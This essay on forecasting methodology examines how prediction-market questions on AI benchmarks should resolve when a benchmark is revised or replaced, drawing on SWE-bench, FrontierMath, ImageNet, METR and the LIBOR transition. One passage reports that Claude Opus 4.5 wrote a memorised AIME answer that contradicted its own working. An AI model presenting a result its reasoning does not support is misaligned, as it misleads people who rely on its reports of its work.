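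A calculation from one model also assumes that moving from Verified to Pro divides every model's odds by the same number. In Gupta and colleagues' data, the divisor is 2.3 for the small model GPT-OSS 20B, about 3 for most of the others and 7.3 for Claude Opus 5. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of all 23 models allows for this variation and converts 90% on Verified to 68% on Pro. An individual model with 90% on Verified could plausibly score from 60% to 75% on Pro. Judging by the two models on either side of 90%, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Opus 5, the Pro score would be about 70%.

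The fitted line predicts Pro from Verified, so converting a Pro score to a Verified score requires a separate fit. That fit converts 68% on Pro to 89% on Verified, while inverting the original line gives 90%. The difference is small here because the two scores are closely related, but it grows as the relation weakens.

The invented question about reaching 90% on Verified moved to Pro under its successor clause. Converting the threshold would change the outcome if the resolver used developer-reported scores, because the best of these, 89.9%, is just short of 90% but above every converted threshold. The top score on Scale AI's own leaderboard, 61.5%, is below nearly all the converted thresholds. The resolver's choice of leaderboard would therefore matter more than the exact conversion.

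### The rebuilt ImageNet

Conversion works better when the new version is built the same way as the old one. ImageNet is a test of recognising objects in photographs, and its scores were a standard measure of progress in the 2010s. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) repeated the original process to build a second test set of 10,000 new images. They took photographs from the same website and a similar period, and gave crowdworkers the original instructions.

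Every model did worse on the new images, usually by 11 to 14 points. The best fell from about 83% to 72%. However, the ranking hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

new score = 1.11 × old score − 20.2

A threshold of 80% on the original test therefore corresponds to about 69% on the new one. The line is accurate to within a point for most of the neural networks that Recht and colleagues highlight. It is much less accurate for a much older method, which scored 35.1% on the original test and 24.1% on the new one. The line predicts 18.8% for that method, while dividing its original odds by 1.77, the figure for a mid-ranked network, gives 23.4%.

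The same experiment on CIFAR-10, a test with smaller images, gave a slope of 1.69, compared with 1.11 for ImageNet. A line fitted to one pair of tests therefore can't be used to convert scores for another pair, even when the same researchers rebuild both in the same way. Recht and colleagues almost recovered the original ImageNet scores by keeping only the easiest of their candidate images, so small choices in cleaning the data can move a threshold by several points.

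### Epoch AI's common scale

Many pairs of benchmarks have few systems in common. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around this by linking many benchmarks at once. The team, from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula predicts the score of model *m* on benchmark *b*:

log-odds of score = α<sub>b</sub> × (C<sub>m</sub> − D<sub>b</sub>)

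C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α sets how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. The fitted formula can convert a threshold on any of the 38 benchmarks to a capability, and then convert that capability to a score on each of the others. The calculation for Opus 4.5 is the special case where both benchmarks have the same α.

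The fit is good on average but too loose to settle a close question. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the formula explains an average of 71% of the variation between models, rising to 81% for those with more than 40. SWE-bench Verified is one of the benchmarks it fits less well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better on it than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse, probably because Anthropic had put more emphasis on coding, a kind of specialisation that a single capability number can't represent.

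Epoch AI now maintains and continuously updates a version of this scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which uses different units. New scores can change the estimates for old models and benchmarks, so a converted threshold could move while a question is open. Adding a second version of a benchmark also gives that benchmark more influence on the scale. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one test into two similar ones doubles its influence.

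### Where conversions break down

When scores are near 0% or 100%, a few tasks can make a large difference to a conversion. Suppose a system scores 80% on Pro and fails 10 of Verified's 500 tasks, for a score of 98%. The odds method then converts 90% on Verified to 42% on Pro. If the system had failed only five tasks, the result would be 27%. At 100%, the odds are infinite and the method gives no result. This sensitivity probably contributes to the low figure calculated from Claude Opus 5's scores, although Pro's broken tasks may also have lowered its Pro score.

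Scores near the bottom, such as o3's 3% on ARC-AGI-2, cause a similar problem. Ho and colleagues think their scale overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks because few models have done well on them yet. A threshold converted soon after a successor comes out is therefore likely to be too low and may need correcting once models improve.

Memorised answers raise the score on one version without raising it on the other. Anthropic found a clear case of memorisation when it tested Claude Opus 4.5 on AIME, a mathematics competition. On one problem, the model's working led to a fraction whose two parts add up to 60,671, but it wrote that they added up to 237, the correct answer. Anthropic had tried to filter such problems out of the training data, but reworded questions and solutions had got through. If models have memorised part of the old test, a link between the two versions' scores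 makes the new test look harder than it is, and the converted threshold comes out too low.

School tests have a milder version of this problem. The National Research Council reports that scores in Kentucky and North Carolina rose faster on the states' own tests than on a national one, as teaching came to match the state tests more closely. Any link between the two kinds of test would gradually have become inaccurate. A $1 million study in the early 1970s linked eight reading tests, but it was obsolete by the time it came out because the tests had changed.

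Newer AI benchmarks often share too few tested systems with older ones to support a conversion. Gupta and colleagues tested 38 models, 17 of them on DeepSWE, the test that Artificial Analysis adopted in place of Pro. Only three of those 17 also have a Verified score, and all three are Claude models. A line through three points can fit well by luck, and a line based only on Claude models couldn't show whether GPT or Gemini models follow the same relation.

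Ho and colleagues ran into the same difficulty when they compared benchmarks with METR's time horizons. Twenty of their 38 benchmarks shared fewer than five models with METR's data. FrontierMath scores explained 97% of the variation in the time horizons, but that comparison included only about ten models.

### Points or months

Forecasters can also measure the gap between two versions in time. Systems passed the human baseline on SuperGLUE 573 days after they passed the one on GLUE, and they reached 85% on ARC-AGI-2 almost eighteen months after reaching 85% on ARC-AGI-1. This calculation requires only two dates, not a curve or systems tested on both versions, but nobody can do it until systems have passed both thresholds.

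The same conversion error, in points, can mean very different delays. The best score on Pro's public tasks rose by 57 points in eight months, or about seven points a month. At that pace, choosing 64% instead of 74% as the equivalent of 90% on Verified would move a date by about six weeks, or somewhat more if part of the rise came from looser limits on the runs. Progress on ImageNet was much slower. When Recht and colleagues allowed each model five guesses per image, the best score fell by 6 points on the new test set, a loss they equate to about five years of progress.

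Forecasters can use Ho and colleagues' scale to estimate the gap between two thresholds in months before systems reach the second. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained about 0.55 units of capability a year, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. GPT-5 is 0.14 units above o3, or about three months of progress at that rate.

This method assumes a steady pace, and the pace may have changed. Ho and colleagues' data suggest that progress sped up in April 2024, from 0.35 units a year to 0.69. The evidence is tentative, since the increase was just below their cut-off for an acceleration, and their method often detected false accelerations in simulated data. If the change was real, a gap between two versions that took a year to close before 2024 would take about six months afterwards.

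## Which version a threshold should apply to, and how a question can say so

Converting a threshold from one version of a benchmark to another can put it several points off, so a resolver usually has to pick one version and apply the original threshold to it. If the resolution criteria don't specify a version, the resolver can use the one that existed when the question opened, the maintainers' current one, or the one that best serves the question's purpose. Failing those, the resolver can annul the question or let the forecasters vote. The opening version is the best default while someone still runs it, but adding a few sentences to the criteria to specify the version works better than any of these options.

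### The version that existed when the question opened

Forecasters knew about this version when they made their predictions, and a later announcement doesn't change what they were asked. Metaculus applies similar reasoning to its own edits. Its administrators may clarify an open question, but they mostly do so soon after it opens, because a clarification that changes the meaning can lower the scores of people who have already forecast.

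Forecaster Eric Neyman raised the issue on Manifold's *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2027?* He thought the fair approach was to use the original problems, apart from small corrections, but wasn't sure anyone would keep reporting separate scores for them. The market's creator ruled that only the original FrontierMath counted.

That ruling no longer decides how the market should resolve. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026), the June revision corrected 123 of the 300 problems in those tiers and removed 5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on the new version, above the threshold. On the uncorrected test, the errors Epoch AI flagged in May would have kept scores to about 67%. The market's creator had excluded new tiers and new problems, and the revision added neither, so a trader could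 argue that the new version is the original test with its mistakes fixed. But the revision corrected or removed 43% of the problems, which is hard to call a small correction.

Some traders had assumed that the low ceiling on scores reflected a limit of the technology. A trading bot that kept betting on No cited an Epoch AI analysis in which current systems stalled at around 70%. Faulty problems may be much of the reason they stalled.

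### The maintainers' current version

One reason to apply a threshold to the current version is that it's the one people still run and most readers would look up. Its maintainers also know the old test's faults better than a resolver does. Manifold's *What will be the highest Epoch Capabilities Index score in 2026?* uses the current version of Epoch AI's common scale, which combines 37 benchmarks. If Epoch AI changes its method or list of benchmarks, the resolver uses the latest official scores at the end of the year. If the scores come to mean something different, the resolver may adjust them to match the old ones or declare the question ambiguous.

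Forecasters also follow the current version in their own work. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland list the switch to METR's Time Horizon 1.1 among their reasons for expecting faster progress. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 for the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming.

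Under this rule, though, forecasters have to predict what the benchmark's maintainers will do as well as how the technology will progress. Polymarket's *AI model scores ≥ 90% on FrontierMath Benchmark before 2027?* (2025) opened seven months before the revision. It refers to "the FrontierMath Exam" and names Epoch AI as the main source, but doesn't specify a version or a tier. An undated copy of the page shows Yes at 83%, with about $86,000 traded. That price makes sense only for the corrected problems, since 90% was almost certainly out of reach on the old ones. Anyone who bought No in November 2025 because they suspected errors in the answer key may still lose the bet, even though the key did contain errors.

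### The version that serves the question's purpose

*Systematizing Epistemics* compares forecasting questions to accounting. American accountants work mainly from detailed rules, while the international system relies more on principles such as consistency and good faith. Detailed rules are predictable, but they fail in situations nobody planned for. If the data source named in a question stops publishing and refers its readers to another, the essay would use the new source, because the old one was only a way of measuring what the question was about. In the discussion below the essay, its author adds that intent should settle unclear wording but not override clear wording.

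The token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes also consider a market's purpose. According to Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents*, an archive of their past decisions, they ask how a reasonable participant would have understood the market when it launched. When MicroStrategy renamed itself Strategy, they treated both names as referring to the same company. By that standard, the creator of the Manifold market on Claude Sonnet 5 was too strict in ruling that a score on a renamed SWE-bench Verified wouldn't count, at least if only the name had changed.

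Resolvers' decisions can be hard to predict. The archive describes two markets, one on a motor race in Detroit and one on New York's mayoral primary, that accepted a consensus of credible reporting. Voters insisted on official confirmation for the race but not for the primary. One reader of *Systematizing Epistemics* objected that wording clear to one forecaster is unclear to another, and that flexible rules work only in small, like-minded groups. A commenter on *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful* saw merit in both precise and flexible rules. Precise criteria often produce outcomes that most people consider a technicality, and demanding that much precision would put many people off writing questions.

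Benchmark questions rarely state their purpose. Someone who asked in 2024 about a score of 85% on ARC may have wanted to know when AI would solve those particular puzzles, which points to version 1, or when it would match people on puzzles it hadn't seen before, which arguably points to version 2.

### A vote or an annulment

A vote on which version to use gives the decision to people with a stake in it. The creator of the Manifold market on a 50% SWE-bench score proposed one in 2024, after traders had taken positions, and a switch to the easier Verified test would have helped everyone who had bet on Yes. If 11 of the 16 traders had bet on No and 5 on Yes, and all voted for their own profit, the switch would lose 11 to 5 however sensible it was. On one reading of the creator's proposal, only the No traders' votes would count, which would protect them from an unfair change but also let them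 block a fair one.

A different problem with Polymarket's votes is that voters don't need to have traded in the market. According to Polymarket Guide, a small group had disproportionate influence over these decisions until mid-2025. For its most important questions, Metaculus instead names a Resolution Council of one or more people, whose decision is final.

Annulment is the fairest choice when careful readers have understood a question in different, equally reasonable ways. Any other outcome gives some of them a bad score for a forecast that was sound on their reading. Metaculus makes this argument, and its administrators annulled the question on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

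Many Manifold traders dislike N/A resolutions. In Manifold's *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?*, one argues that people should ask about unclear criteria before they trade, and that a trader's demand for N/A afterwards is a sign that the market shouldn't resolve that way. Another points out that the creator's answer is public, so someone else may trade on it before the person who asked. A compromise suggested in the discussion is to resolve to a percentage. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* adds that annulling questions gives people less reason to take part.

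Annulment can distort forecasts before it happens. Suppose that in 50 of 100 equally likely futures, progress is fast and a system passes the threshold, while in the other 50 progress is slow and none does. Maintainers tend to revise a test when scores are high, so suppose they revise it in 40 of the fast futures and 10 of the slow ones. If every revision leads to annulment, the question is scored in only 10 fast futures and 40 slow ones. A forecaster who wants a good score should then answer 20%, although the chance that a system passes the threshold is 50%.

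One commenter on Manifold's *[ACX 2026] Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* expected it to resolve N/A because METR's tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models. The market copies Metaculus's resolution, so if Metaculus annulled its question, both would be cancelled.

### How the rules perform on the earlier cases

| Rule | Does it give an answer? | Could forecasters have predicted it? | Does it favour one side? | Does it work once nobody runs the old test? |
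|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version at opening | Yes for GLUE (June 2019) and the full SWE-bench (No in 2024) | Usually | Favours No if hidden faults limit scores, as on FrontierMath | No. ARC-AGI-1 lost its official contest in 2025 |
| Current version | Usually. Unclear for SWE-bench Verified, which its maintainers kept after OpenAI dropped it | Rarely. METR's correction came 11 days after its first estimate | Favours Yes after repairs (FrontierMath) and No after a harder replacement (ARC-AGI-2) | Yes |
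| Purpose | Only if the purpose is clear. "85% on ARC" fits two versions | Partly | Depends on the resolver | Yes |
| Vote | Only if someone holds it. The SWE-bench market shows no sign of one | Only by guessing how traders will vote | Favours the side with more voters | Yes |
| Annulment | It ends the question without an outcome, as with FrontierMath's Tier 4 | Not without a stated trigger | Favours whoever was losing | Yes |

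MATH isn't in the table because the choice between the full test and its random sample rarely matters.

The version in use when the question opened does best on the first two criteria. It would have settled the GLUE and SWE-bench questions, and forecasters could have told from the question alone which version applied. Once nobody reports scores on that version, annulling the question is safer than switching to a harder benchmark, because asking about the same percentage on a harder benchmark changes the question. Questions that name a dashboard and a date, like Good Judgment Open's, are an exception because their wording already refers to the current version.

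### First published or corrected scores

A question that names a version can still leave unclear which score counts if a tester later changes a published one. The Manifold market on OpenAI's next model after GPT-4 used the "first published results" and ignored any improvement from further training. Under that rule, a developer can't make the model pass by upgrading it later. Read literally, the rule keeps the first score even if it was a mistake.

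Metaculus allows questions to resolve on early results and change if the final results differ, as sometimes happens with elections. It may also reverse a resolution that was wrong given the information available at the time. A resolution based on METR's 14.5-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 would arguably meet that test, since the curve-fitting mistake was already there when METR published it. The Time Horizon 1.1 figures from January are different because METR had changed the tasks, so the new numbers aren't evidence that the old ones were wrong.

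Polymarket's voters generally prefer final data, according to Polymarket Guide. Polymarket's earthquake markets stay open for 24 hours after a qualifying quake in case seismologists revise the magnitude. Benchmark scores have no scheduled final figure, so a question has to specify its own cut-off for revisions. A 24-hour window would have missed METR's correction, but a 60-day window would have covered both that and OpenAI's move from 477 to 500 SWE-bench tasks about a month after GPT-5's launch.

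A corrected score with a cut-off is better for questions that resolve on a fixed date. The first published score suits markets that pay out as soon as a system passes, because reversing a payout is messy. Either works if the criteria specify it.

### Two objections

Applying the threshold to the version in use when the question opened follows the question's wording, but the question stops being useful if that version turns out to be flawed or models have memorised it. For example, an 85% threshold on the uncorrected FrontierMath mostly tests whether the answer key is right.

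One reply is that forecasters can allow for known faults. One trader on the Manifold market, for example, wanted a separate market on the solvable problems. This works only if people know roughly how many faults there are, and the error rates that traders cited there, 5% and 10%, turned out to be far too low. The objection is therefore strongest when the faults are hidden, and nobody can write a rule for hidden faults in advance.

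Memorisation is harder to deal with because there is no corrected score to use instead. The Manifold market on METR's doubling time lets the resolver adjust or disqualify scores if a model gained substantially from seeing the tasks in training. No standard method exists for calculating the adjustment, so the clause mainly leaves the decision to a named person, Eli Lifland. He had the same role in the 2025 survey, so he had committed to staying anonymous on its leaderboard, as he explains in AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

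The other objection is that following successors lets a third party change what a question means. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro in February and withdrew the recommendation in July, so a question tied to its advice would have changed each time. The third party may also have an interest in the scores. Epoch AI discloses that OpenAI funded FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of its problems. That doesn't suggest that OpenAI influenced the June corrections, but traders with money at stake might reasonably want a rule that doesn't depend on an interested party.

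Sticking to the old version doesn't entirely remove the maintainers' power over the outcome, since they can stop running the test. A question can reduce that power by accepting repairs but not replacements. The Manifold market on the ARC Grand Prize limits it differently, with a successor clause that can add a way to reach Yes but can't remove one. An easier successor could still lead to a Yes resolution.

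### Drafting remedies

A question that pins a benchmark version should specify the problems, the scoring code and the limits on each run, as well as the version's name. For FrontierMath, it could specify Tiers 1–3, the v2 release of 12 June 2026 and the 285 problems that remain private. A score above 85% on those problems requires at least 243 correct answers. The SWE-bench maintainers number the releases of their testing setup and intend releases with the same first number to differ only in minor ways, so a question can fix the first number and allow routine updates.

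A successor clause should specify who can name the successor, by what date, and whether the question can switch benchmarks more than once. It must also specify what happens to the threshold, because an unchanged percentage on a harder test usually favours No. The clause should ensure that a result already achieved on the old version still counts.

*Systematizing Epistemics* warns that clauses for unlikely cases can make a question worse, and gives the example of a rule that uses the last value published under the old method. If the maintainers revised the test in 2026, such a rule would resolve a question that runs to 2030 on a 2026 score.

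A minimum coverage requirement limits how many tasks a tester can leave out. On SWE-bench Verified, a 98% minimum would exclude OpenAI's runs on 477 tasks and Epoch AI's runs on 484, while a 95% minimum would accept both. Counting the missing tasks as failures removes any advantage from leaving them out, and would lower GPT-5's score from 74.9% to 71.5%. Tasks can also go missing within a run. In November 2025, Epoch AI began to accept FrontierMath runs in which up to 2% of the problems failed to complete. That allows up to five incomplete problems out of 285, which are worth 1.8 points.

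A named value date fixes when the resolver reads the score. It should include a time zone, because 8 p.m. on 31 December in New York is already 1 January in UTC, the default on Metaculus. The Good Judgment Open question on Humanity's Last Exam specifies when and where to read the score but has no rule on corrections. At one point its forecasters gave a 34% chance to a top score of 50% to 55% and a 45% chance to one between 55% and 65%. If about 5% of the exam's official answers are wrong, correcting them could move a score from the first range to the second.

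Naming a backup source also helps. Manifold's *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam* uses Scale AI's leaderboard if it is still up to date, and otherwise a consensus of reliable sources.

A question writer can ask about the old and new versions separately, and Metaculus can put both questions on one page as a question group. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much forecasters think the version matters. The writer can also use a Metaculus conditional pair, which links a yes-or-no question about whether the maintainers will revise the test to another about whether a system will reach the threshold. Forecasters give two probabilities for the second question, one if the maintainers revise the test and one if they don't. Metaculus annuls the forecast for the case that doesn't happen.

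Instructions for handling benchmark changes have to stay short enough to apply. Metaculus' *Question Writing* advises question writers to plan for a source that stops publishing, but the site rejects most questions that would take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve. Bosse and colleagues found that careful resolution by hand took 13 minutes on average, even with AI assistance and for questions that didn't involve disputed benchmarks.

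### A model question

The question below uses the invented case of a 90% threshold on SWE-bench Verified and opens on 1 January 2026.

*Will any AI system score at least 90% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2026?*

1. Purpose: the question is about how well AI systems repair real software. The purpose matters only where the other rules are silent.
2. Version: the test is the set of 500 tasks that OpenAI released on 13 August 2024, graded with the code that the SWE-bench maintainers had published by 1 January 2026.
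3. Coverage: the tester must run at least 475 tasks, and any task left out counts as failed. The system may not look up the projects' later history.
4. Source and date: the SWE-bench maintainers, Epoch AI, Vals AI or the system's developer must publish the score by 23:59 UTC on 31 December 2026. The resolver uses the figure shown on 1 March 2027, so later corrections don't count.
5. Corrected editions: if the maintainers correct or remove no more than 25 tasks in total, scores on the corrected edition also count. Scores on a more heavily revised edition or a successor don't.
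6. Missing scores: if no score has reached 90% and none of these sources has tested a system released after 30 June 2026, the resolver annuls the question. Otherwise it resolves No.
7. Companion: a second question applies the same threshold and dates to the 731 public tasks of SWE-bench Pro.

The question works fairly well in the case it was written for. OpenAI changed its position on Pro twice, but that doesn't affect the result. Claude Mythos Preview's 93.9% in April resolves the question Yes, and would have done so even if Anthropic had left out 20 tasks. By mid-September the best developer-reported score on Pro was 89.9%, so the companion question was still open, and a reader could see that the two tests gave different results. But although rule 3 stops a system from looking up the answers, it doesn't stop it from using memorized ones. The resolver also has no quick way to check which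 grading code a developer used.

This rule works less well for FrontierMath. Suppose the question had asked for 85% on Tiers 1–3, with the original problems pinned and the same 5% limit on corrections. The June revision changed 43% of the problems, so Claude Fable 5's score of 87% wouldn't count. The problems are private, so outsiders can't rerun the old set. If Epoch AI tested no later system on it, the resolver would have to annul the question just as AI systems had become good enough to pass a sound version of the test. If Epoch AI did test one, errors in the original problems would probably keep its score below 85%, and the question would resolve No.

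Changing rule 5 to allow any number of corrections and removals, but no additions, would fix this. However, SWE-bench Verified could then count as a corrected edition of the full SWE-bench, because it is the full test with 78% of the tasks removed. Systems score about half as much on the full test as on Verified. No single limit handles both cases well, and the companion question helps more here than a more refined rule would. For FrontierMath, that question should use the maintainers' current version.

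Rules 2 and 4 can conflict for METR's time horizons. Suppose the threshold is 12 hours, the deadline is 28 February 2026 and the resolver reads the figure 60 days later. METR published 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 on 20 February and corrected it to 11 hours 59 minutes on 3 March. The question resolves No under rule 4, which allows the correction, but Yes under rule 2, which keeps the old scoring code and its result of 14.5 hours. Rule 5 doesn't help, because METR hadn't changed any tasks. The question needs another sentence saying that a correction to a published score counts even if it comes from a change in the scoring code.

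### What happened when LIBOR ended

Banks and investors have also had to replace a benchmark, one named in contracts worth hundreds of trillions of dollars. LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was an interest rate based on banks' daily estimates of what it would cost them to borrow from one another. Regulators decided to phase it out because of a manipulation scandal and because banks were making too few such loans to support the estimates. Its main replacement for US dollars was SOFR, the Secured Overnight Financing Rate, which the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculates from actual overnight loans backed by US government debt.

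Many older contracts had no workable successor clause. Some would have fallen back on the last published LIBOR figure, turning a variable interest rate into a fixed one.

SOFR is usually lower than LIBOR because the loans behind it are safer and shorter, so replacing LIBOR with SOFR alone would have moved money from lenders to borrowers. To prevent this, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association, which writes standard contracts for the industry, added a fixed spread to SOFR equal to the median difference between the two rates over the previous five years. An announcement by the UK regulator on 5 March 2021 set the date for the calculation, which gave 0.26161 percentage points for three-month dollar LIBOR. In 2022 the US Congress applied the same spreads to many American contracts that lacked a usable fallback.

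If a loan charged three-month LIBOR plus 2% and SOFR averages 5% over a quarter, the loan's new rate is 5% + 0.26161% + 2%, or about 7.26%.

Conversion was possible because both rates measured the cost of borrowing dollars in the same units, and because five years of data gave about 1,250 daily pairs to compare. The spread was still only an approximation, since three-month LIBOR rose more than a percentage point above SOFR in March 2020. SWE-bench Verified and Pro have no comparable record. In the largest set of matched runs, which covers 23 models, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 25.9 points lower on Pro than on Verified, and Qwen3-Coder-Next scored 14.6 points lower. A score of 90% on Verified would convert to 64% on Pro if the first difference were used as a fixed spread, and to 75% if the second were.

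Small errors also matter less for a loan than for a threshold question. If the spread is wrong by 0.1 percentage points, one side of a $1 million loan loses $1,000 a year. On a question with a 90% threshold, an error of 0.1 points can decide the outcome, as it would have if the score on Pro had been 89.9%.

Question writers can still copy the derivatives industry's timing. It agreed on its formula more than a year before the final spread was known, so neither side could choose the method that suited it. A successor clause could name a tester in advance and convert the score using the median difference between the two versions across all the systems that tester runs on both. This would work better for questions that ask for the best score on a date than for those with a threshold, because forecasters would lose only part of their score for an error of a few points in the conversion.
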